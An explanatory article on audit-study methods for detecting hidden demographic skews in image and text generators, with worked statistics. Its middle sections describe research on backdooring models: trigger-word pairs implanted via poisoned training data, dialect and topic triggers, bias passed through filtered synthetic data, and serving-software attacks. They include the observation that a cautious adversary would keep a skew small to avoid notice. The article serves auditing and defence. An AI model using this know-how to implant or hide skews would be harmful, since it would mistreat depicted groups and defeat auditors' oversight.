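# Audit-study methods for detecting hidden demographic skews in image and text generators

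## What audit studies are and how they carry over to generative models

An audit study is an experiment that compares responses to requests that differ in only one feature. Social scientists developed the method to measure discrimination. For example, two applicants with the same qualifications but different ethnic backgrounds apply for the same job or flat, and the researcher records how each fares. Researchers now also use audit studies to test whether some detail of a request to a text or image generator changes which people the model depicts or how it treats them.

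Researchers use audit studies because other evidence on discrimination is weak. A survey may show that Black workers earn less than White workers with the same schooling, but employers see things about applicants that no survey records, which could explain the gap (Bertrand and Duflo 2016, *Field Experiments on Discrimination*). Asking employers directly is also unreliable, because discrimination is illegal and stigmatized. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, knows of no research project since the late 1980s that got clearly truthful answers from employers about it. In an audit, the researcher creates the applicants and so knows exactly how they differ.

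Activists and private organisations ran the first audits in the 1940s and 1950s. The earliest large published study that Gaddis could find took place in England in the late 1960s. William Wentworth Daniel's team sent trios of applicants (usually a White English person, a White immigrant and a Black person) to seek jobs, housing and services. These were in-person audits, in which trained testers meet the employer, landlord or seller. In a later one, 38 testers used the same script to bargain for 306 cars at 153 Chicago dealerships, and the dealers quoted White men lower prices than they quoted women or Black men.

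In-person audits have several weaknesses. No two testers are alike in everything but race, even after training together. Testers also know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally act in ways that produce the expected result. In-person audits are also expensive, so a study has few pairs, and one badly matched pair can account for the finding.

In a correspondence study, the researcher sends fictitious applications on paper or online instead of sending people, and usually signals the applicant's group through the applicant's name. Two British researchers ran the first one in 1969, with 256 applications for 128 jobs. The outcome is cruder than in an in-person audit, because a fictitious applicant can receive an invitation to interview but never a job or a wage.

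### Two résumé experiments

In the best-known correspondence study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with close to 5,000 invented résumés. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to pick names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not identify them as African-American names, even though they were distinctively African-American in the birth records.

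Most advertisements received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and a random draw decided which résumé at each level got a Black-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. Readers easily confuse this gap with the relative difference, which is about 50% more callbacks for White-sounding names.

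Assigning the names at random lets the researcher test whether they caused this gap. Each résumé has two possible outcomes with a given employer, one under each name, but the researcher sees only one. If the researcher had chosen the names by hand, one group might have received better résumés. A random draw is unrelated to the résumé's quality, its address or the reader's mood, so over many résumés the two groups are alike on average in everything except the name, including things nobody recorded. Any gap too large for chance to explain is therefore an effect of the name.

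The effect of a name is narrower than the effect of race. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and a name can also hint at social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for an effect of class using data on mothers' education and found little relationship between a name's social background and its callback rate. Similarly, an auditor who adds a phrase to a generator's prompt measures the effect of that phrase together with everything it suggests.

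In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. A job normally received four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for region, timing and the other details the researchers varied, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

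Discrimination varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero because some companies clearly favoured men and others favoured women. Similarly, an overall average would not reveal the effect of a phrase that lowers the share of women in one kind of picture and raises it in another.

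### A generator as a source of random outputs

Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, model each employer as having one callback probability for White applicants and another for Black applicants. The employer discriminates if the two differ. An employer that discriminates may still treat everyone in a small study alike. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, about 88% of the advertisements showed equal treatment, mostly because nobody got a call. An employer that ignores race can also appear to discriminate by chance. If it receives two applications from each group and calls back two of the four, it will pick the two White applicants one time in six.

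This description fits a generator even better than it fits an employer. An image generator usually starts each picture from fresh random noise, and a text model usually picks each next word by a weighted draw, so the same prompt gives different results each time. Each prompt therefore has a probability for each kind of output, such as the probability that an engineer in the picture is a woman. Many text models also have a setting that removes the randomness. When it is used, the auditor varies the rest of the request many times and counts how often the model gives a particular answer.

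A demographic skew is a shift, not specified in the prompt, in which groups a generator depicts or how it treats them. Because it is a shift in probabilities, it is a property of a large set of outputs, not of any single one. A trigger is a word, phrase or context that causes a skew or makes it larger. A skew is implanted if someone deliberately put it into the model or the surrounding system, and accidental if the model learned it without anyone intending it. The pictures may look the same in both cases.

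A hypothetical image generator shows women in 30% of its pictures of engineers. Someone suspects that the share falls to 25% when the prompt contains "annual report".

A few pictures will not settle this. Ten pictures of engineers will contain no women about 3% of the time if the true share of women is 30%, and about 6% of the time if it is 25%. Ten men in a row would be unusual under either share, so seeing them barely helps to tell the two apart.

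### The statistical terms

Suppose the auditor makes 100 pictures with the phrase and 100 without it, and counts 25 women in the first set and 30 in the second, a drop of 5 points. A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If auditors computed 95% intervals in many studies, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from a drop of about 17 points to a rise of about 7, so the 200 pictures don't show whether the phrase lowers or raises the share of women. By comparison, the estimate by Kline and colleagues has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.17 points. Two standard errors either side of the estimate give an interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.4 points, which is well above zero.

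A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if, when no true difference exists, chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A significant difference may still be unimportant, because with enough pictures even a drop of a tenth of a point would be significant.

A false positive is a test result that signals a skew where there is none. At the 5% significance level, about one in twenty comparisons on a generator with no skew will produce one. Power is the probability that a test detects a skew of a stated size if it exists. With 100 pictures per wording, the power to detect a fall from 30% to 25% is about 12%. The auditor would miss a real skew of that size about seven times out of eight, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that no such skew exists.

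### What changes when a model replaces the employer

The most obvious advantage of auditing a generator is that the test can be repeated many more times. Kline and colleagues could send each job only eight applications, and they left a day or two between pairs so that employers would not notice. A generator will answer the same prompt thousands of times, and no recruiter has to spend time on fictitious applicants. The requests still place some burden on the service. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports an outside audit of ChatGPT that spread its requests over staggered sessions, with varying delays, and collected no more data than it needed.

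Researchers adapted the résumé experiment to language models early. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) had ChatGPT screen CVs under names that suggested nine ethnic or national groups. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching posts in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight language models then rated them. The models generally rated women somewhat above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat above White ones. The team also asked the models which race and gender each version suggested, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. This check served the same purpose as Bertrand and Mullainathan's street survey, at almost no cost. Gaebler and colleagues warn that the results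 may not hold for other tasks or applicant pools, and some similar studies have found gaps in the opposite direction.

Researchers can sometimes also compare different versions of a model, which has no real counterpart among employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the design of Kline, Rose and Walters on fourteen models, with 24,024 matched pairs for each. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). Kline, Rose and Walters found almost the same gap, 2.1 points, among human employers, but Gao and colleagues quote that figure as 1.6 and so call the model's gap larger. The thirteen later models showed either no clear gap or one of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Testing only one model would therefore have given a misleading picture of how language models behave in general.

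Most outside auditors have only black-box access. They can send requests and examine the outputs, but they cannot inspect the model's internal numbers, its training data or any hidden instructions that the operator adds to a request. The method still works, since audits of employers don't require seeing how an employer reaches a decision either. But with this access, auditors can measure only the whole system, meaning the model together with whatever surrounds it, as it was during the test. The operator may change any part of it afterward.

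How an auditor asks the question also matters, perhaps more than people used to résumé studies would expect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But whether the model rated or ranked the applicants had an effect comparable in size to the demographic ones. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from an audit of deception in conversation, where the choice of judge and the standard of evidence could change which system scored better.

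Two difficulties are larger with a model than with an employer. The model may respond differently to prompts that resemble a test than to those of ordinary users, and the number of possible triggers is much greater. A résumé study varies a few features chosen in advance, whereas a hidden trigger could be any word or combination of words. A vocabulary of 20,000 words contains almost 200 million pairs. Testing many phrases also produces many false positives. If a generator has no hidden triggers, testing a thousand phrases at the 5% level will still yield about fifty apparent ones. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. Gao and colleagues divided the 5% by their fourteen models, which left about 0.36% for each, and two of the smaller racial gaps, 0.37 and 0.40 points, were no longer significant.

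## How hidden demographic skews arise and how large they are

A stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes a small skew easier to miss, so an auditor planning a test needs some idea of how large a hidden skew is likely to be and what triggers it. Both depend on how the skew arose. Someone may have altered the training data or the software that runs the finished model, the operator may add instructions that users never see, or the model may have learned an association that nobody intended.

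Researchers created the implanted skews described below to test whether a skew could be implanted. These skews tend to be large because a demonstration needs a clear effect.

### Altered training data in image models

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. If someone slips in pictures that share a feature their captions never mention, the model may learn to add that feature whenever certain words appear in a prompt. Security researchers call this a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger sets it off.

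The most useful measurements come from *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in revised form at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 as *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*. The team altered versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, so that a pair of everyday words changed an unrelated feature of the picture. The pair is a composite trigger, meaning it takes full effect only when two or more elements occur together. In one case, using "doctor" and "reading" together made the model draw a dark-skinned doctor.

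For each type of prompt, the team used 300 prompts and made 20 images from each, first with the altered model and then with the original, "clean" one. A second AI model classified each image by whether it showed the target attribute. When the prompt contained both words, 80.8% of the altered model's images showed it, compared with 18.2% of the clean model's. With only one of the words, the averages were 32.6% and 13.2%. With neither, they were 7.7% and 7.3%. Two other demographic attributes followed a similar pattern.

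| Target attribute (trigger words) | Neither word: altered / clean | One word: altered / clean | Both words: altered / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned doctor ("doctor", "reading") | 7.7% / 7.3% | 32.6% / 13.2% | 80.8% / 18.2% |
| Female professor ("professor", "cinematic") | 7.0% / 6.4% | 48.8% / 15.3% | 68.5% / 8.6% |
| Old Chinese person ("Chinese", "eating") | 14.1% / 12.2% | 36.2% / 27.6% | 68.8% / 43.9% |

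The clean model's figures also change a good deal with the prompt's wording. It showed an old Chinese person in 43.9% of images when the prompt contained both "Chinese" and "eating". An auditor who had only the altered model could easily attribute its entire 68.8% to tampering. Comparing the two models on the same prompts is also safer than comparing one-word prompts with two-word prompts, because those sets differ in more than the trigger. Many of the one-word prompts came from real users, whereas GPT-4 wrote all the two-word prompts.

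The measured skew also depends on how varied the prompts are. When the team made 1,000 images from the single prompt "a photo of a doctor reading a book", every one showed a dark-skinned doctor. The lower figure of 80.8%, from 300 varied prompts, is a better guide to what users would see.

#### Why leakage from single words helps

The altered model was supposed to behave normally unless both words were present, but part of the skew also appeared in prompts with just one. "Doctor" alone gave 33.9% in the altered model and 16.6% in the clean one, and "reading" alone gave 31.1% and 9.8%. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could therefore test 20,000 words one at a time and then combine only the suspicious ones, instead of testing almost 200 million pairs.

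The leak was also fairly easy to detect. If the true rates were 32.6% and 13.2%, an auditor who made 100 images with each model and ran a single planned test at the 5% level would detect the difference about nine times in ten. A search through thousands of words would need more images per word, because testing that many words requires a stricter threshold.

However, leakage isn't guaranteed. Another backdoor turned the wall behind a president yellow when the prompt contained "president" and "writing". Together the words raised the rate of yellow walls from 13.5% to 50.2%, but either word alone raised it by less than 2 points on average. Naseh and colleagues treat leakage as a flaw in their method and found they could reduce it, so a skilled adversary might leave much less for an auditor to find.

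#### Why a cautious adversary would aim lower

A skew as large as 80.8% is hard to hide from regular users. If a service returns four pictures at a time, all four would show a dark-skinned doctor in about 43% of batches at that rate, compared with about one in 900 from the clean model. Naseh and colleagues point out that users are more likely to notice a bias as its rate approaches 100%, so an adversary would want an increase that has some effect without standing out.

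In the "annual report" example, no user would notice a small shift. If women make up 30% of the engineers, all four pictures will show men 24% of the time. If the share falls to 25%, this happens 32% of the time. Yet a million pictures would then show about 50,000 fewer women. An auditor who plans only for shifts of 25 to 63 points, as in the three demographic cases above, would miss this change.

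Ordinary quality checks wouldn't catch even the large shifts. The altered model's pictures matched their prompts about as well as the clean model's, because a picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading satisfies a request for a doctor reading. Further training on clean data weakened the bias but did not remove it. The attack is also cheap, at $10 to $15 according to the published version. Possible attackers include an employee, the company itself, someone who releases a modified open model, and an outsider who posts altered pictures where a developer's web crawler may collect them. One response is to use an automated detector, such as the one Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) describe in *AutoDebias*.

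### Altered training data in text models

In a text model, a particular word, a topic, or the way a user writes can trigger a demographic skew.

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared word triggers with topic triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations. The word triggers were everyday words such as "truck", "honestly" and "Report". The study assumed that the attacker builds the model and so has full control over its training. It measured the model's attitude to abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI rather than demographic skew, but it shows how the two kinds of trigger behave. Another language model rated how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1.

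The unaltered model, Meta's Llama 2, scored 0.13. After training meant to make it more negative, average scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.22 for methods with word triggers and from 0.21 to 0.48 for those with topic triggers. Training meant to make it more positive had little effect, lowering the score to 0.10 at best, because the model was already quite positive about all three topics. The same limit applies to demographic skews. If a generator shows women in only 5% of its pictures of engineers, nobody can lower that share by more than 5 percentage points.

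Matched tests can miss a skew when a whole topic triggers it, rather than a specific phrase. Suppose the trigger is corporate finance in general, and "annual report" sets off the skew only because it belongs to that topic. An auditor who compares "annual report" with "yearly accounts" will find no difference, because both phrases set off the skew. The control prompt has to be about a different topic, which makes it harder to keep everything else about the two prompts the same.

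In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect as the trigger. They trained two small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with a few prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. The training answers to the AAVE prompts were toxic and drew on racial stereotypes. They then gave the models prompts in AAVE and the same prompts translated into standard American English, and used a program called Detoxify to score how toxic the models' answers were. This is close to an audit study of how a model treats people, with dialect varied in place of the names in a résumé experiment.

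When about 5% of the training examples were altered, the smaller model scored 23.84 on AAVE prompts and 11.5 on standard English ones. The larger model scored 35.07 and 4.47. When none of the data was altered, the gap between the dialects was only 0.3 points in the smaller model and 4.5 points in the larger one.

The results were erratic, though. Mixing the same 200 altered examples into a larger body of clean data raised the smaller model's AAVE score to 66.1, but the larger model's was only 2.43. The larger model scored 16.58 with 50 altered examples but only 1.45 with 100. Abbas and colleagues suggest complex interactions with model size and other factors. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the swings, and the table of results gives no margins of error. The study is good evidence that a dialect can act as a trigger, but an auditor can't use it to predict how large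 an effect a given amount of altered data would have.

The results also depended on which outcome was measured. In some settings the toxicity score stayed below 1, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, still flagged racial stereotypes in the answers. An auditor who measured only offensive language would have missed these stereotypes, because an answer can be polite and still portray the user as lazy or criminal.

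### Skews passed on through harmless-looking data

A careful reader might have spotted the altered examples in the studies above. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that a skew can also pass through text that never mentions the group concerned. Many developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is written by other models. Cho and colleagues weakened the safety training of one model, the teacher, and instructed it to treat a stereotype as fact, for example that men are naturally better leaders. The teacher then wrote stories, code and solutions to maths problems. The team filtered out everything that referred to the group, even indirectly, and trained ordinary models, the students, on the rest.

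They tested the students with BBQ, a set of questions that name people from different groups but don't give enough information to choose between them. A question might ask which of two people would make the better leader, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score multiplies the model's tendency to pick the stereotyped answer by the share of questions it gets wrong, then by 100. Training on the stories raised the average score over four stereotypes by 25.2 points in Llama, 19.5 in Mistral and 16.4 in OLMo, three families of open models. Each result is the highest the model reached during training, so the typical effect is somewhat smaller. Training on computer code raised the scores by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points. Training on maths had no meaningful effect, presumably because a correct solution leaves little freedom in how to write it.

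The effect depended on the teacher's safety training and usually required a student from the same model family. Stories from a teacher with its safety training intact slightly lowered the bias score. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points with stories from a Mistral teacher but by 6.6 with stories from a Llama teacher, and OLMo's fell by 2.7 with the Llama stories. Training on data from an unrelated model is therefore less risky, though the risk was still substantial for some stereotypes.

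This kind of skew appears whenever the group comes up, without needing a trigger phrase. Comparing answers to prompts with and without some phrase wouldn't reveal it, because both sets would be equally skewed. An auditor would need to compare the model with another model, or with a standard such as BBQ where the right answer is known. Tests of general ability wouldn't reveal it either, since the students' scores in science, maths and coding hardly changed.

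Someone with access to the training data can also screen it with a score proposed by Cho and colleagues, which measures how much more likely each text becomes when the model receives the stereotype as an instruction. They compare this with the effect of 20 harmless sentences of the same form, such as one about volcanoes being powerful and unpredictable. They flag the dataset if the stereotype's effect stands out clearly from those of the harmless sentences.

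The score flagged 15 of 24 tainted datasets and none of 12 clean ones. With only 12 clean datasets, there would be a 7% chance of seeing no false alarms even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%. The score flagged all six datasets with a religious stereotype but only one of six with a gender stereotype, so it would be a poor tool for detecting the kind of skew in the engineer example. The user also has to know which stereotype to look for.

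### Changes outside the model

All the skews described so far are in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but skews can also come from the surrounding system. In *Noise Out, Bias In*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) added a skew through the serving software, which runs the model and delivers its answers. They worked with diffusion language models, which write text by filling in blanks over many rounds. The added software adjusted the model's internal signals during generation, without changing the weights or the user's prompt.

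Before the attack, the model picked the Black person slightly more often than the alternative on BBQ questions with no correct choice between the groups. The software widened this gap by 14.9 percentage points. Versions aimed at Arab and old people widened the corresponding gaps by 22.5 and 37.2 points. The attack left some traces, since 7.8% of answers were unusable with the version aimed at Black people, compared with none before.

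Anyone who downloaded and tested this model would find nothing wrong, but an outside auditor who sent requests to the live service could detect the skew, so black-box access is sometimes an advantage. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar attack on image generators, in which a module between the prompt and the generator makes pictures subtly more positive or negative without retraining the model. The module adds no fixed visual feature, so an auditor who only counted women and men might see no change.

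It is much simpler for the operator to edit the user's prompt or add hidden instructions to it. The purpose may be good, as when OpenAI began adjusting requests to DALL·E in 2022 to make its pictures more diverse. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that adding such instructions increased diversity in 38.6% of the gender cases it tested and 54.7% of the race cases. In about two thirds of those cases, the pictures also became less accurate about the people they were meant to show.

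Hidden instructions that aren't about demographics can also affect them. Many recent image generators first pass the prompt to a language model, whose built-in instructions tell it how to interpret and expand the request. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) measured how far the people in the pictures were from an even mix of groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the built-in instructions lowered the average score only slightly, from 0.902 to 0.890 in one generator and from 0.876 to 0.867 in another. Instructions written for each prompt to avoid stereotypes lowered the scores to 0.844 and 0.790. But in a separate test with plain job titles, a fixed fairness instruction made both generators slightly more skewed, so an operator who adds one in good faith may increase the skew.

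### Associations that nobody intended

Models also learn skews from ordinary data. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) analysed about 2.3 million images from 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs. The models tended to show men by default and exaggerated existing gender norms. Biases differed between models, and larger models were not noticeably less biased. An auditor who uses an untampered model for comparison must therefore allow for that model's own associations.

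Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that looks for natural-sounding prompts with the most skewed results. Given some of these prompts, the widely used generator Stable Diffusion XL showed men up to 95% of the time. Because the program searches for extremes, we can infer little from this figure about the effect of a typical phrase.

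In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) used four generators to make 66,240 images of people in 92 occupations, placing them in scenes that either suited the job or had nothing to do with it. The scene mostly changed the composition and camera framing, while the people's apparent demographics, clothes and tools usually stayed much the same. It would therefore be somewhat unusual for "annual report" to change the share of women by several percentage points, though an average over many scenes can't rule out a strong effect from one phrase.

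The size of a skew can also depend on the format of the picture. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) gave image generators prompts about two people that didn't specify which of them had a particular trait or problem. Commercial models such as GPT-Image-2 followed the stereotype in 25.9% of photos. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher in storyboards and 18.2 points higher in comics.

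Asking Google's Nano Banana 2 for a comic instead of a photo made bias more visible without making the model lean further towards the stereotype. With English prompts, the model followed the stereotype in 45% of comics and 17% of photos, but it also went against the stereotype more often in comics (36%) than in photos (10%). A comic has to tell a story, so the model could less often leave open which person had the stereotyped trait. When it did choose, it followed the stereotype in 55% of comics and 63% of photos.

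Accidental skews in text models' decisions can be much smaller than the demographic shifts that researchers implanted in image models. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Models released since 2024 either showed no clear gap or favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The suspected 5-point drop in the engineer example is about as large as the biggest of these gaps.

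### The routes compared

The sizes below are on different scales, so only those given in percentage points are roughly comparable.

| Route | Trigger | Measured size | Who could know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered training data, image model | A word or pair of words | 25 to 63 percentage points with both words (Naseh and colleagues) | Whoever altered the data; the developer may not |
| Altered training data, text model | A word, topic or dialect | Negativity up from 0.13 to averages of 0.17–0.48 (Das and colleagues); toxicity 12 to 31 points higher for AAVE at 5% altered data (Abbas and colleagues) | Whoever altered the data, possibly the developer |
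| Harmless-looking synthetic data | None | Bias score up 16 to 25 points after training on stories (Cho and colleagues) | Whoever produced the data; the developer who uses it may not |
| Serving software | None needed; whoever controls the software chooses when it acts | 15 to 37 percentage points (Hashmi and colleagues) | Whoever controls the software; the model's developer may not |
| Hidden instructions or prompt edits | Any request, or only those the operator selects | Changes of about 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Park, An and colleagues) | The operator, who may know the instruction but not its effect |
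| Accidental association | Ordinary words, topics or picture formats | Up to about 6 percentage points in hiring decisions (Gao and colleagues); 10 to 18 more stereotyped pictures per 100 in storyboards and comics (Park, Min and colleagues) | Possibly nobody, until someone measures it |

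## Stating the suspected skew as a measurable difference

Because skews can be measured on different scales, an auditor who suspects that a particular phrase causes a skew needs to choose one quantity and define it exactly before generating anything. The right definition depends on whether the audit measures which people the generator depicts or how it evaluates people described in the prompt.

### Depicting people and judging people

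In a résumé experiment, the applicant's name is the treatment and the callback is the outcome. A prompt for a picture of an engineer contains no name to vary. The auditor varies the suspected trigger instead and records who appears, so demographics become the outcome:

> trigger effect = share of women with the trigger − share of women with the control wording

The control wording is the same prompt with a comparable phrase in place of the trigger. In the engineer example, the trigger effect is 25% − 30%, or −5 percentage points.

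A text model that screens job applicants doesn't choose who they are. The auditor has to supply the group, usually through a name as in the résumé studies, and then ask whether the trigger changes the gap between groups:

> gap = average score for group A − average score for group B
>
> trigger effect = gap with the trigger − gap with the control wording

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) defines a gap of this kind as the probability that the model favours one group minus the probability that it favours the other, averaged over many scenarios. The gap runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning equal treatment. It was usually larger when the model had to choose between two people than when it judged each one alone, so the auditor also has to say which kind of judgment the hypothesis is about.

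An experiment on job advertisements shows how the calculation works. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small open models rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited candidates with identical qualifications. Some advertisements used words like "competitive" and "decisive", and others used words like "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 7.53 with the cooperative wording and 6.72 with the competitive wording, while men averaged 7.11 and 6.85. Women went from 0.42 points ahead of men to 0.13 behind. The trigger effect is the change in this gap, −0.55 points.

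Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested women's and men's scores separately and found a significant fall only for women. This doesn't show that the gap between women and men changed, because men's scores also fell, and the difference between the two falls could be due to chance even though only one was significant. To show that the gap changed, an auditor has to test that change directly.

The gap under each wording also matters. When the advertisements switched from equal-opportunity language to phrases like "seamless cultural fit", Black candidates' average rating fell by 2.20 points and White candidates' by 1.00, a trigger effect of −1.20. But Black candidates still scored slightly higher, at 6.25 against 6.16; their lead had shrunk from 1.29 points to 0.09. Without a neutral advertisement for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the exclusionary wording and how much from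 the inclusive wording.

A trigger can also be a whole context. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that language models showed little bias when they screened candidates with simple prompts. When the prompts also included a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates.

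Both groups must have the same applications under both wordings. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that rewording the instructions at first seemed to change the gap between Black and White applicants by −0.32. But the two groups had different applications, and correcting for this reduced the change to −0.01.

### Why the trigger effect is not enough

A trigger effect shows that a phrase changes who appears, but not that anyone tampered with the model, because ordinary words do this too. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial generators for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", making 400 pictures per wording with each. In OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, women made up 36.2% of the pictures of "a person", 72.5% of those of "someone" and 0.8% of those of "a human being". These differences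 are as large as those in the tampered models described earlier, though nobody suspects a planted trigger here. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* reports that an ordinary generator associates reading with women, and "reading" is also half of the trigger in the "doctor" and "reading" backdoor.

The auditor therefore runs the same prompts through a reference model, a comparable model believed to be free of the suspected skew, and subtracts:

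> excess trigger effect = trigger effect in the suspect model − trigger effect in the reference model

Economists call this a difference in differences. It removes any effect the phrase has on both models and any constant difference between them. It also works for a text model that judges people, where each trigger effect is already a change in a gap. It requires a larger sample because more measured values contribute random error.

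The figures from Naseh and colleagues for "doctor" and "reading" illustrate the calculation. In the altered model, the share of pictures with a dark-skinned person rose from 7.7% with neither word in the prompt to 80.8% with both, a trigger effect of 73.1 percentage points. In the clean model, the share rose from 7.3% to 18.2%, or 10.9 points. The excess trigger effect is 73.1 − 10.9 = 62.2 points.

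Subtracting the clean model's effect changes that result only modestly, but it changes the result for "Chinese" and "eating" much more. Those two words raised the share of old Chinese people by 54.7 percentage points in the altered model and by 31.7 in the clean one. The excess due to the tampering was therefore 23.0 points, less than half of the apparent effect.

### Separating a combination from its parts

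With a composite trigger, the auditor also wants to know how much of the excess comes from each word alone and how much appears only when the words occur together. Statisticians call the extra effect of the combination an interaction. The auditor calculates it by subtracting the sum of the single-word effects from the effect of both words together.

| Change from prompts with neither word, in percentage points | Altered model | Clean model | Excess |
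|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" alone | 26.2 | 9.3 | 16.9 |
| "Reading" alone | 23.4 | 2.5 | 20.9 |
| Sum of the single words | 49.6 | 11.8 | 37.8 |
| Both words | 73.1 | 10.9 | 62.2 |
| Interaction | 23.5 | −0.9 | 24.4 |

The single words thus account for 38 points, and combining them adds about 24 more. In the clean model, the combined effect of the two words is roughly the sum of their separate effects.

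A trigger pair need not have a positive interaction. "Professor" and "cinematic" together had an excess effect of 59.3 points on the share of female professors, less than the sum of their separate excess effects of 44.4 and 21.5 points. "Professor" alone already raised the share of women to 59.7% in the altered model, so "cinematic" could not add its full single-word effect.

The measured difference also depends on which words stay in the control prompt. Control prompts with neither "doctor" nor "reading" don't specify a doctor, so part of the 73.1 points comes from changing the subject of the picture. An auditor interested in doctors would keep "doctor" in every prompt and treat only "reading" as the trigger. Adding "reading" then raises the share by 46.9 points in the altered model and 1.6 in the clean one, an excess of 45.3. Both excesses are correct, but 62.2 measures the effect of adding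 both words, while 45.3 measures the effect of adding "reading" to prompts that already contain "doctor". Because the prompt sets differ in more than the trigger words, subtracting the clean model's effect isolates the trigger's effect exactly only if those other differences affect both models equally.

### Choosing a benchmark

Cai and colleagues define bias as the share of pictures with some attribute minus the "desired" share, but their formula doesn't specify what the desired share is. For engineers, one candidate is the share of women in US architecture and engineering occupations, which was 19% in 2025 (710,000 of 3,675,000 people), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

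| Benchmark | Comparison for engineers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% women | Every group should appear equally often, whatever the occupation |
| Population or occupation statistics | 19% women | Pictures should mirror the workforce, and the statistics cover the right jobs, country and year |
| Reference model | The same prompts in another model | Without the skew, the phrase would affect both models equally |
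| Earlier version | The same prompts in an older release | The older release had no skew, and no other change altered the phrase's effect |
| Matched control phrase | 30% women | The two phrases differ only in the feature under test |

Choosing equal shares or workforce figures as the benchmark can reverse the conclusion. Adding "annual report" to the prompt lowers the share of women by 5 points, but the share stays above the workforce's 19%. The phrase therefore moves the pictures closer to the US workforce and further from equal shares. Either benchmark can help an auditor judge whether the pictures are fair or accurate, but neither is needed to find out whether the phrase changes them.

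*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) treats the fairness target as a choice to declare in advance, with equal shares as one of three settings. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) instead takes a "true" distribution from census data and online statistics, and assumes 50% where precise figures are hard to find. For example, it estimates that 25.5% of Mexican people have a moustache by halving the male share of the population.

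Even good statistics may not fit the prompt. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion with US workforce data. For "scientist" it used 48% women, a figure that covers fields ranging from physics, at about 20%, to psychology, at about 75%. For "cleaner" it used 46%, although women make up about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids. The models showed women in only 8 to 20% of the pictures of cleaners, so women are underrepresented by any of these figures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which one is used.

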